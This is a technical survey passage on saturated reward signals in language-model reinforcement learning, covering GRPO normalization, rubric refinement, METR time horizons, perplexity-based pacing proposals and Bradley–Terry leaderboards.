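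Grading successes can still be useful because a model's correct answer may not follow from its reasoning. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, trained a model to answer questions about images. With a pass-or-fail reward, its accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the share of answers that were both correct and consistent with the model's own reasoning rose only from 47.3% to 47.4%. In one case, the reasoning arrived at −11, but the model then gave the correct answer, 10. When a judge model also scored each response's reasoning, the share of correct and consistent answers reached 52.3%. When the same judge instead ranked the correct responses, with ties allowed, the share reached 54.7%. Using average scores from a process reward model lowered it to 46.8%, so adding detail to a reward doesn't automatically improve it.

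### How a tie-breaker takes over

Developers usually give a quality score a small weight so that correctness stays in charge. Let the reward for rollout i be

Rᵢ = cᵢ + λqᵢ,

where cᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, qᵢ is the quality score and λ is its weight. If every rollout is correct, the mean reward is 1 + λq̄, where q̄ is the mean quality score. The standard deviation is λs, where s is the standard deviation of the quality scores. GRPO's advantage is then

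Aᵢ = λ(qᵢ − q̄) / (λs + ε) ≈ (qᵢ − q̄) / s.

The weight λ cancels as long as λs is much larger than the small constant ε. Suppose λ is 0.01 and all eight solutions in a group are correct, four with a quality score of 0.80 and four with 0.81. Their rewards differ by only 0.0001, but their advantages are almost exactly −1 and +1. A group with four wrong and four correct solutions would produce the same advantages.

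In a group with both correct and incorrect rollouts, λ still controls how much quality affects the advantage. If λ = 0.1 and quality scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, a typical quality difference changes the reward by 0.01. When seven of eight rollouts are correct, the rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.33, so this difference changes the advantage by about 0.03. When all eight are correct, it changes the advantage by 1, about 33 times as much.

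All-correct groups become common as the model improves, so training can shift from correctness to the tie-breaker without anyone changing λ.

Researchers have found this cancellation in several settings. *The Overthinker's DIET* (2025) derives it for penalties on long answers. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves it for groups in which every attempt fails, and confirms it by varying λ. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) covers training in which the majority answer is treated as correct. In that setting, all the rollouts may give the same wrong answer, and the tie-breaker then controls what the model learns from those mistakes.

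Bounding the reward doesn't help. The reward-shaping method PAR deliberately flattens high scores with a sigmoid, which turns leads of 4 and 5 points over a reference response into rewards of 0.982 and 0.993. But in a group of two, each reward lies one standard deviation from the mean, so the advantages are −1 and +1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that standardizing a group of two keeps only the sign of the difference.

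The sigmoid's flattening remains if the group also contains a weak response. With a third response that only equals the reference, and so has a reward of 0.5, the three advantages become −1.41, 0.68 and 0.73. The two strong responses are almost tied, as intended. So GRPO undoes the flattening mainly when all the responses are already near the top, which is where the flattening was supposed to help.

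Small differences are also more likely to be noise. If eight solutions are equally good and the judge's scores vary at random, the standardized advantages are as large as if the differences were real. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) analyzes a reward made of true quality plus noise and concludes that dividing by the standard deviation is harmful when rewards are noisy and close together. With a learned reward model, removing the division improved the quality and variety of responses.

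### Keeping the tie-breaker small

The simplest repair is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *Learning When to Think* (2026) does this for a reward that shrinks slightly with each token of reasoning. In an all-correct group, the advantage is then λ(qᵢ − q̄), so small differences stay small. In mixed groups, however, the repair also weakens the signal from real failures on nearly solved problems, because the update's factor changes from √(p̂(1 − p̂)) to p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the share of correct rollouts. A group with one failure in eight gets 66% as much weight as an evenly split group under the first factor, but only 44% under the second.

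*The Overthinker's DIET* standardizes correctness and the penalty separately, then multiplies the penalty's advantage by its weight. In an all-correct group, the resulting advantage is λ(qᵢ − q̄)/s. The weight λ again controls the penalty's influence, but that influence no longer depends on how much the penalties differ, so pure noise gets as much weight as a clear difference.

Another approach limits λ according to how many rollouts failed. When nearly every response is correct, even some correct ones must get negative advantages if they are longer than average, as *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) notes. To prevent this, *SmartThinker* (2026) caps the weight of its length reward at

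λ ≤ e / (q̄ − q_min),

where e is the share of wrong rollouts and q_min the lowest length reward in the group. If that lowest reward is 0.5 below the mean, the cap is 1 when half of sixteen rollouts fail and 0.125 when only one does. It is zero when none fail. *APR* (2026) avoids the problem by switching to DAPO, which discards all-correct groups. Both methods keep the tie-breaker from taking over, but they also give up on learning from solved problems.

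### Ranking attempts with the same result

Behavioral Self-Rewarding, a method for training software agents described in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), combines several of these safeguards. The agent makes eight attempts at a programming task, and tests sort them into passes and failures. The same model then judges pairs of attempts that had the same result. It compares failures by how much progress they made toward the real bug, and passes by how efficient, well targeted and safe they were. The judge is also given a reference solution, which the agent never sees.

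The comparisons become rewards in four steps:

1. A Bradley–Terry model turns the pairwise preferences into one score per attempt, giving more weight to strong preferences.
2. The scores are standardized within the set of attempts that had the same result. Call the standardized score z.
3. A *soft dead zone* sets scores near the average to zero. If |z| is at most 0.5, the output is 0. Beyond that, its size is tanh((|z| − 0.5)/0.5), which rises smoothly from 0 toward 1, and it keeps the sign of z. A score of 0.6 gives 0.20 and a score of 1 gives 0.76.
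4. The remaining scores are centered, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, and multiplied by an amplitude.

The amplitudes for passes and failures must add up to less than 1, so the worst pass always scores higher than the best failure. In the main experiment, the researchers graded only failures, with an amplitude of 0.15.

The dead zone offers limited protection against trivial score differences because it is applied after standardization. Standardized scores always have the same spread, however small the original differences were, so at least one attempt falls outside the zone unless all the scores are tied. The zone therefore removes middling attempts rather than trivial differences. Also, if one attempt stands out and the other seven are nearly equal, only that attempt falls outside the zone, and centering its score sets its bonus to zero.

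The training algorithm is the stronger defense. Wu and colleagues use LOOP, which subtracts the average reward of the other attempts but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the amplitude doesn't cancel. If all eight attempts fail, no advantage can exceed about 0.17. If four pass and four fail, the tests alone produce advantages of about ±0.57. Under GRPO, the advantages in the all-failed group would be about as large as those in the mixed group.

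After 270 training steps, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified with the method and 31.0% without it. After 400 steps, the scores were 34.7% and 32.1%. The method raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 34.4% to 35.5%, a gain within the variation between evaluation runs. Judging added about 20% to the training time, but the smaller model did better after 270 steps with the method than after 400 without it, so longer training doesn't explain its gain.

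The next table compares which attempts received the extra reward, using the 14B model after 270 steps.

| Attempts graded | Average score | Solved at least once in three tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 45.0% |
| Failures, with random rewards | 30.9% | 42.8% |
| Passes only | 32.0% | 44.0% |
| Passes and failures | 33.1% | 44.6% |
| Failures only | 33.2% | 46.6% |

Random rewards of the same size didn't help, so the information in the rankings matters. Grading only the passes raised the average by one point but slightly reduced the number of tasks solved at least once. These differences are small, and the model solved only a third of the benchmark, so it was far from saturation. The experiment gives good reason to grade failures, but little evidence that grading successes would help a model that rarely fails.

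### Sharpening the top of the scale

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that reward errors do the most damage among the best responses. They consider a policy trained to maximize a proxy reward r minus β times the KL divergence from the initial policy π₀. The ideal solution multiplies the initial probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward:

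π(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β).

A smaller β means stronger optimization. Suppose the true reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the initial policy's responses, and the proxy is a function f of the true reward with the same even spread. The KL divergence then depends only on β. The new policy's average true reward, which is also its win rate against the initial policy, is

∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)].

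Here f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of a response with proxy score u. The proof substitutes the exponential solution into the average, then uses the even spread to rewrite that average as this integral.

The weight e^(u/β) makes errors among the top responses matter most. At β = 0.2, the top tenth of responses has 40% of the total weight and the bottom tenth has 0.4%. Reversing the order within the top tenth therefore does about 90 times as much damage as reversing it within the bottom tenth.

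The formula also reproduces overoptimization. If the proxy reverses the order of the top half, the win rate rises to about 63% as optimization gets stronger, then falls toward 50%, no better than the initial policy. If it reverses only the top tenth, the win rate peaks at about 92.5%, then falls slightly to 90%. In this model, errors confined to a small fraction at the top therefore limit the gain but can't erase it. Zhang and colleagues also show that a proxy that ranks the top 10% correctly does nearly as well as a perfect one at moderate KL divergence, even if it misgrades everything else.

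These results depend on strong assumptions. Assuming that true reward is evenly spread is fairly harmless, since we can replace quality with a percentile. Assuming that the proxy is a fixed function of true quality is more restrictive, because two equally good responses must then get the same score, however much they differ in length or style. The theory also assumes that training reaches the ideal solution and that the proxy's errors stay the same along the way. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, much of the harm seemed to come from the proxy getting worse as the policy moved away from the proxy's training data.

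To score the best answers more accurately, Zhang and colleagues refine rubrics by comparing very good ones. GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. The method uses this rubric to score a pool of candidate answers, then has GPT-4.1 identify what distinguishes the top two and add or sharpen criteria. The process repeats with the revised rubric. Two excellent answers about a patient with serious symptoms had tied until the rubric included a new criterion, calling for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer met.

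The researchers used each set of rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The varied pairs came from a pool of 16 answers by several strong models.

| Rubric | General prompts | Health | Finance |
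|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined on one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined on one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined on four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined on four great, varied pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The comparison between one good pair and one great pair is the most informative because the number of refinements is the same. In longer training runs on health and finance, unrefined rubrics and those refined on one pair led to an early peak and then a rapid decline. The decline came much later with rubrics refined on several varied pairs.

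GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the results. Zhang and colleagues used one model for both to avoid confusing bad rubrics with differences in taste between two judges, but the win rates therefore measure agreement with GPT-4.1. The scores on HealthBench, which uses expert-curated criteria, are better evidence of real improvement. They rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the best ones.

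The refined rubrics were still far from accurate at comparing strong answers. They agreed with GPT-4.1's preference on 47.9% of pairs, up from 40.3%. Ties counted as errors, so this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many pairs tied. If a fifth did, the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on 60% of the rest, but if none did, they performed slightly worse than chance.

### Sharpen or flatten?

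This advice seems to contradict Fu and colleagues, who flattened the top of the reward scale with PAR. Both methods are motivated by the concern that errors among the highest scores do the most harm. Flattening reduces the influence of those scores, while refining rubrics is meant to make them more accurate. We can't use the theorem to decide which is better, because it requires the proxy to have the same spread as the true reward, and a flattened reward doesn't.

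Flattening makes sense when developers have no reliable information about the best responses, which is common with a learned reward model. Sharpening makes sense when they can get excellent examples and a judge that can tell them apart for relevant reasons. Developers could test whether a reward distinguishes reliably between high-scoring responses by having independent experts compare pairs of them, counting ties separately from errors. If the reward agrees with the experts no better than chance, its distinctions among those responses should carry little weight.

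### Grading tasks by how long they take people

Benchmark designers can also leave each attempt as a pass or fail and grade the tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. The calculation fits a curve of the form

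p = σ(a(log h − log t)),

where t is the human time, h the time horizon and a the steepness. This is the exam formula again, with human time as the measure of difficulty. Unlike a percentage score, the horizon has no built-in maximum.

METR hires professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which mainly cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each model six times on each task. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do every two-hour job, or that it has an even chance on each one. It also doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

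The scale has no maximum, but the length of the available tasks limits what it can measure. If a model completes nearly all the long tasks, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and the number estimated to take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described the benchmark as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or about two years of progress at the average pace from 2019 through 2025.

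In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview and a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, it released another update with much longer, more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the skills models need for AI research have also become more difficult to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Longer tasks can therefore extend the scale for work that a program can check, but they are less informative about work that needs a person's judgment.

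### Pacing AI by text prediction

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, without using pass marks or task lengths. The model assigns a probability to each token of the text. Its *loss* is the average of −log(probability), and its perplexity is e raised to the loss. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the average uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Small improvements remain visible because the scale is continuous and a large text provides many predictions.

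In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using this measure to compare models across companies and to inform shared safety standards. Under his proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and wouldn't cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures on November 22. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on November 30 for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before each step.

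Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on December 4 with the company's own loss figures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit, the first being that it measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses what reinforcement learning adds. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

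The second drawback is that developers could game the measure. On a leaderboard they want the lowest possible loss, but under a limit they would want to keep the loss above it. Kaplan argues that they could change the training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of behavior that departs from human intentions. Kaplan suggests also tracking the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

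Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading closed models, a cap could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov cautions that the estimate may not hold for them, especially if a cap led companies to put more effort into methods whose gains perplexity doesn't measure.

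## Do comparisons between attempts avoid the ceiling?

Perplexity avoids a maximum by using a continuous scale. Developers can also judge which of two attempts is better instead of scoring each one separately. A *relative reward* depends on how an attempt compares with others, so there is no perfect score, and a better attempt can always beat the current best.

### A scale without a top

Reward models use the Bradley–Terry model to turn a gap in scores into a probability. It can also estimate a strength s for each competitor from the results of many contests, where A beats B with probability σ(s_A − s_B).

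Suppose A beats B in 75 of 100 contests. The odds are 3 to 1, so the gap in strength is ln 3, or about 1.10. Leaderboards usually rescale this so that odds of 10 to 1 equal 400 points, which makes the gap 400 × log₁₀ 3, or about 191 points. If B has a rating of 1,000, A gets 1,191. If C then beats A in 75 of 100 contests, C gets 1,382, and the model predicts that C would beat B 90% of the time, even if the two have never met. A competitor that beat C at the same rate would extend the scale by another 191 points.

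Win rates still saturate. A lead of 800 points means winning 99% of the time, and a lead of 1,200 means winning 99.9%. If C plays only B and wins every contest, the best-fitting rating gap is infinite, so the results give only a lower limit on C's strength. The scale stays useful only while strong competitors have opponents who sometimes beat them.

### Tournaments between attempts

In training, the competitors are usually several attempts by one policy at the same task, so they tend to be well matched. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used such contests in *ArenaRL* (2026) to train agents on tasks without an answer key, such as planning a trip within a budget. When a judge model scored each attempt separately, the scores bunched together as the policy improved, for example between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. The judge's score for the same attempt also varied between readings, by about as much as scores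 differed between attempts. GRPO's standardization then amplified this noise.

In ArenaRL, the judge reads two attempts side by side and scores both. It does this twice, with the order swapped, because judges can favor whichever attempt comes first or second. A tournament turns the results into a ranking of N attempts, and the attempt in place k, counting from 0 for the best, gets the reward

1 − k/(N − 1).

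GRPO standardizes these rewards, so with eight attempts the advantages are always ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22, whether the winner is far ahead or barely distinguishable from the rest.

Comparing every pair takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 28 for eight attempts and 120 for sixteen, so the researchers tried layouts that need fewer. The table shows how often two judge models preferred the trained agent's travel plan to a fixed plan from a strong commercial model, excluding ties.

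| Layout | How it works | Comparisons for eight attempts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | – | 16.4% |
| Anchor | Every attempt meets one reference attempt | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | Attempts with equal records meet, for three rounds | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | An attempt drops out after two defeats | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | Anchor results set the pairings for a knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
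| Round robin | Every attempt meets every other | 28 | 32.9% |

Seeding keeps the strongest attempts from eliminating each other in the first round. The seeded knockout did about as well as the round robin and used half as many comparisons. The test has only 250 requests, so each win rate has a standard error of roughly 3 points, and the smaller differences between layouts may be due to chance.

With sixteen attempts per group, the seeded knockout reached 41.8%. GRPO with separate scores stayed at 16.4%, no better than before reinforcement learning. On research reports, ArenaRL's win rate was 64.3% and GRPO's was 25.2%, counting only questions with a valid report. ArenaRL's agent produced one for 99 of 100 questions and GRPO's for 17, so GRPO's win rate is based on very few reports.

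These experiments don't isolate the effect of comparing attempts. In the separate-scoring runs, the judge was given only the final answers, while ArenaRL's judge was also given the reasoning and tool use. ArenaRL's training judge was also one of the two evaluation judges, although the evaluation judges' verdicts agreed with people's 73.9% of the time.

### Is comparing better than scoring?

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison, using the same 7-billion-parameter model and judge throughout. The model wrote eight research reports per question, and the judge either scored them separately, compared every pair, or ran knockout tournaments. In each match the judge had to name a fixed number of winners, and each win earned a point. Some runs repeated the tournament with new random pairings. Rescaling the points then gave the best report in the group 1 and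 the worst 0.

| How the judge assessed the reports | Judge calls per question | Training time | Score after 600 steps | Score after 1,100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately (best of five methods) | 8 or more | about 11 hours | 42.8 | 50.7 |
| Every pair | 28 | 89 hours | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| One knockout | 7 | 60 hours | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 63 hours | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 68 hours | 52.3 | 47.8 |
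| Four knockouts | 28 | 73 hours | 46.3 | 55.0 |

Comparing every pair had a clear lead after 600 steps, but by 1,100 steps the best separate-scoring method had caught up, and separate scoring takes much less compute. The tournament results also vary widely. Three knockouts gave the best score at the first checkpoint and the worst of the four at the second. Each setting had only one training run, so luck may explain much of this. Yang and colleagues report a gain of 4.5 points over comparing every pair, but that is for the best of ten tournament settings. The ten settings averaged 51.8, and four did worse than comparing every pair.

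Some of the advantage seems real. When a different judge model graded the models trained for 600 steps, the four trained with tournaments scored between 38.6 and 43.1, while the one trained by comparing every pair scored 35.5.

It is surprising that a knockout could do better than a full set of comparisons, which contains more information, but the way a knockout distributes rewards may explain this. In one knockout among eight reports, four get no points and the winner gets three. The winner's advantage is then about +2.0, compared with +1.5 under evenly spaced rewards, so the knockout puts more emphasis on the best report. Nobody has tested this explanation.

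An experiment with image generation separates the effect of comparing attempts from the effect of the judge. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on scores from each of two reward models. With one, the colors became garish and image quality collapsed around step 160 while the score kept rising. With the other, UnifiedReward, the images became unnaturally dark. Both reward models gave nearly equal scores to images made from the same prompt, and GRPO enlarged the small differences.

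The researchers then used a model that compares two images, and rewarded each image with its win rate against the others in its group. On a test of how well images match their prompts, the generator scored 61.3 before training, 63.6 after training on UnifiedReward's scores, and 69.5 after training on these win rates. Training on win rates also did not produce the garish and dark images.

As a control, Wang and colleagues kept UnifiedReward as the judge but converted its scores into win rates by counting the higher-scoring image in each pair as the winner. This greatly reduced the drift toward darkness but raised the test score by only 0.7 points over training on scores, to 64.3. The other 5.1 points of the total 5.8-point gain came from adding a judge that compares images directly.

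Win rates still let small differences count too much, since a lead of 0.001 is a win, but they limit the reward for an extreme score. If seven images score close to 0.80 and one scores 0.90, ordinary GRPO gives the leader an advantage of about +2.6, while a full ranking gives it +1.5. The control may have reduced the drift because an unusually dark image with a very high score earned no more than a narrow winner would.

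### A winner among equals

When eight reports are equally good, a judge that must choose still picks winners, and the policy gets a full-sized update based on chance. Repeating the tournament doesn't solve this in Tournament-GRPO, because rescaling stretches any remaining difference in points to the full range from 0 to 1. The rewards therefore stay spread out even when they carry no information about quality. The judge's choices also become more random as attempts become more alike. With a gap of 0.1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, the better attempt wins only 52.5% of the time.

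The simplest remedy is to let the judge declare a tie and give each side half a win. A group of equal attempts then has equal rewards, and GRPO correctly gets no learning signal from it. Judging each pair in both orders helps to detect ties, because a judge that picks whichever report it reads first in both orders has no consistent preference between them.

If one of eight bad attempts is slightly better than the rest, it gets the same reward as the best of eight excellent attempts, even when ties are allowed. An absolute check can prevent this, such as the tests that Behavioral Self-Rewarding runs before it ranks attempts.

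A relative reward also can't track progress. In a round robin without ties, the average win rate stays at 50% however much the policy improves. Yang and colleagues make the same point about tournament rewards and use a separate test to measure progress.

### The missing level

*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that differences between responses can't reveal how saturated a criterion is. In its setup, a judge compares pairs of responses and scores each response out of 10 on every criterion of a rubric. Suppose three responses score 2, 3 and 4 on one criterion. Adding 5 to each score gives 7, 8 and 9. The differences stay the same, as does any reward based on them, but the average rises from 30% of the maximum to 80%. In general, adding a constant b to all the scores on a criterion changes its saturation by b/10 without changing any comparison.

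Because the level of a score matters for deciding what to work on next, Huang and colleagues use differences in score to reward responses and levels to weight the criteria. They estimate a criterion's saturation, P, by dividing its average score by the maximum, with the best responses in the group counting more heavily in the average. They then multiply the criterion's usual weight by roughly (1 − P)², so the multiplier at P = 0.9 is 1/25 of the multiplier at P = 0.5.

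This raised three models' average scores over six benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.5 points compared with the best fixed weights. On the criteria that were initially hardest for a 7-billion-parameter model, its average score was 5.7 out of 10, compared with 5.2 under fixed weights, and its score on the easiest criteria hardly changed. But the method needs a judge that gives trustworthy absolute scores, and the main reason for using comparisons was that such scores are hard to get.

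### Leaderboards based on votes

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site calculates ratings from these votes using the Bradley–Terry model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about two million comparisons. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

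*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on LMArena and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. To see how much selection alone could raise a rating, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the copies' margins of error overlap, and says any developer may submit as many versions as the site has capacity for.

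A gap of 17 points is small, corresponding to a win rate of 52.4%. But when a company publishes only its highest rating, luck inflates the published figure. The margins imply a standard error of about 11 points per rating, so the best of ten identical copies would score about 17 points above its true strength on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows private testing of several versions, but labels a model's score preliminary until enough new votes arrive after its release. If the final rating uses only those new votes, this removes the part of the gain that comes from luck. Companies can still choose the version that voters like best. With Llama 4, for example, Meta entered a version customized for human preference, according to a statement by the site quoted by Willison (2025). The Decoder reports that the version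 without this optimization did significantly worse.

Training on the site's data can have a similar effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of this data in a training mixture from zero to 70%, a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on prompts from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited. A high rating therefore partly reflects how well a model fits this site's users and prompts.

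*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive responses are to typical users, not performance on long tasks with real consequences. That seems too sweeping, since users can recognize many good answers. But when users can't check whether an answer is right, they are more likely to vote based on its presentation.

### Preferences that go in circles

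The Bradley–Terry model assumes that strength lies on a single line, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should usually beat C. Real preferences need not work this way. Suppose a judge always picks the response that is better on at least two of three criteria:

| | Accuracy | Brevity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | middle | worst | best |
| C | worst | best | middle |

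A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and tone, and C beats A on brevity and tone. The judge is perfectly consistent, but no response beats both of the others, so the winner of a knockout tournament depends on the pairings.

A leaderboard's ranking can depend on how often each pair of models meets. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 60% of their contests. If every pair meets equally often, all three get the same rating. But if A and B meet 900 times and each of the other pairs only 100 times, A's rating is about 59 points above B's, with C's halfway between. A is now first, even though C beats A. More votes in the same proportions would make the ratings more precise without making the ranking more meaningful.

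Testers can look for circles by comparing the predicted win rate for each pair with the actual one. They can also keep separate ratings for different kinds of task, or make sure that every pair meets equally often. Equal meetings require a very large number of comparisons when there are hundreds of models, and the pool changes as models retire. Singh and colleagues found that the site had quietly stopped showing users 205 of 243 public models, and they warn that such removals can make the remaining ratings unreliable.

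### Rating attackers against defenders

The same formula can describe red teaming. If attacker i has strength aᵢ and defender j has strength dⱼ, the chance that an attack succeeds is σ(aᵢ − dⱼ). Two attackers that both break an old model nearly every time may differ clearly against a newer one, and the formula puts both sets of results on one scale. The scale also captures progress among strong defenders. If one attack in 2,000 succeeds, the defender is about 1,320 points ahead, and halving that rate adds 120 points. Estimates at this end of the scale rest on few successful attacks, so they are noisy unless very many attacks are run.

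A rating can't show what kinds of failure remain. Suppose attacker A breaks defender 1 in 90% of attempts and defender 2 in 10%, while attacker B does the reverse. Each attacker succeeds half the time overall, so the rating formula gives all four the same strength and predicts a 50% success rate for every pairing. This hides the fact that each defender has a weakness that one attacker exploits in 90% of attempts. Developers need the full table of results to see these weaknesses, and they also need a measure of how serious the successful attacks are. A defender can also rank first and still be unsafe if all the others are worse.

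### Fixed opponents

Keeping one opponent fixed, as the reward-shaping method PAR does in training, makes win rates comparable over time. Benchmark designers can use the work of human experts as the opponent. If graders see a model's report and a professional's without knowing which is which, a win rate of 50% means they prefer the model's report as often as the professional's. That is easier to interpret than a rating of 1,400. The win rate still depends on which experts took part and whether the graders can spot mistakes hidden by good presentation.

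A fixed opponent also brings the ceiling back. Once a model wins 98% of its contests against the experts, a better model can raise that rate by at most two percentage points. The testers can add a stronger opponent and keep both opponents on the same scale by having them play each other. But each link between opponents adds error. If the stronger side wins 75 of 100 contests, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 40 Elo points. After four such links, the standard error of the gap between the first opponent and the last is about 80 points, so small improvements over several generations of models can be too small to detect.

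## When does a fix change what is being optimized?

A fix for a saturated signal should restore information about the old goal, but it can also replace that goal with a new one. The difference is easiest to see in pass-or-fail training, where a formula describes the goal.

### The goal behind the update

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several common algorithms maximize the average of h(p) over all questions, where p is the pass rate and h is an increasing function that depends on the algorithm. REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient algorithm, scales the update for each response by its reward. Its h(p) is p, so it maximizes the average pass rate. Rejection sampling trains only on the responses that passed, and its h(p) is close to log p. For GRPO, h(p) is close to 2 arcsin √p.

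The GRPO result follows from the derivative

d/dp (2 arcsin √p) = 2 × 1/√(1 − p) × 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p)).

The gradient of p itself is the average, over sampled responses, of (r − p) times the gradient of the response's log-probability, where r is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Multiplying by the derivative turns (r − p) into (r − p)/√(p(1 − p)), which is GRPO's advantage with the true mean and standard deviation in place of the group's.

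The derivative of h is the weight an algorithm gives to a small gain in the pass rate on one question. The last row of the table gives the weight for GRPO with real groups of eight rollouts.

| Algorithm | Weight on a small gain | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling, idealized | 1/p | 2 | 1.01 |
| GRPO, idealized | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 2 | about 10 |
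| GRPO, groups of eight | depends on group size | 1.86 | 2.61 |

Idealized GRPO gives a nearly solved question five times the weight of a half-solved one, but the nearly solved question still produces the smaller update. The weight multiplies the gradient of p, which is p(1 − p)(g₊ − g₋), where g₊ and g₋ are again the average changes favoring correct and wrong responses. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for the half-solved question and about 0.01 for the nearly solved one. After weighting, the factors are 0.5 and about 0.1, the same √(p(1 − p)) that limits the update in the bound from Mahrooghi and colleagues. The signal therefore still vanishes as p approaches 1, but GRPO shrinks it less than REINFORCE does.

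Small groups bring the weight down further. With eight rollouts, a question with a 99% pass rate produces a mixed group only about 8% of the time. The other groups give an update of zero, which no weight can enlarge. Near p = 1, almost every mixed group has exactly one failure. Such a group occurs with probability of about 8(1 − p) and has a standard deviation of √7/8, so the average factor is √7(1 − p). Dividing by p(1 − p) gives a weight that tends to √7, or about 2.65. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) gives the general limit for groups of G rollouts, √(G − 1).

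The group size is therefore part of GRPO's objective. Going from 8 to 16 rollouts raises the weight of a question with a pass rate of 0.99 from 2.61 to 3.73. A question with a pass rate of 0.95 needs 69 rollouts to get 95% of its idealized weight, according to a calculation in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026).

### When the choice of goal matters

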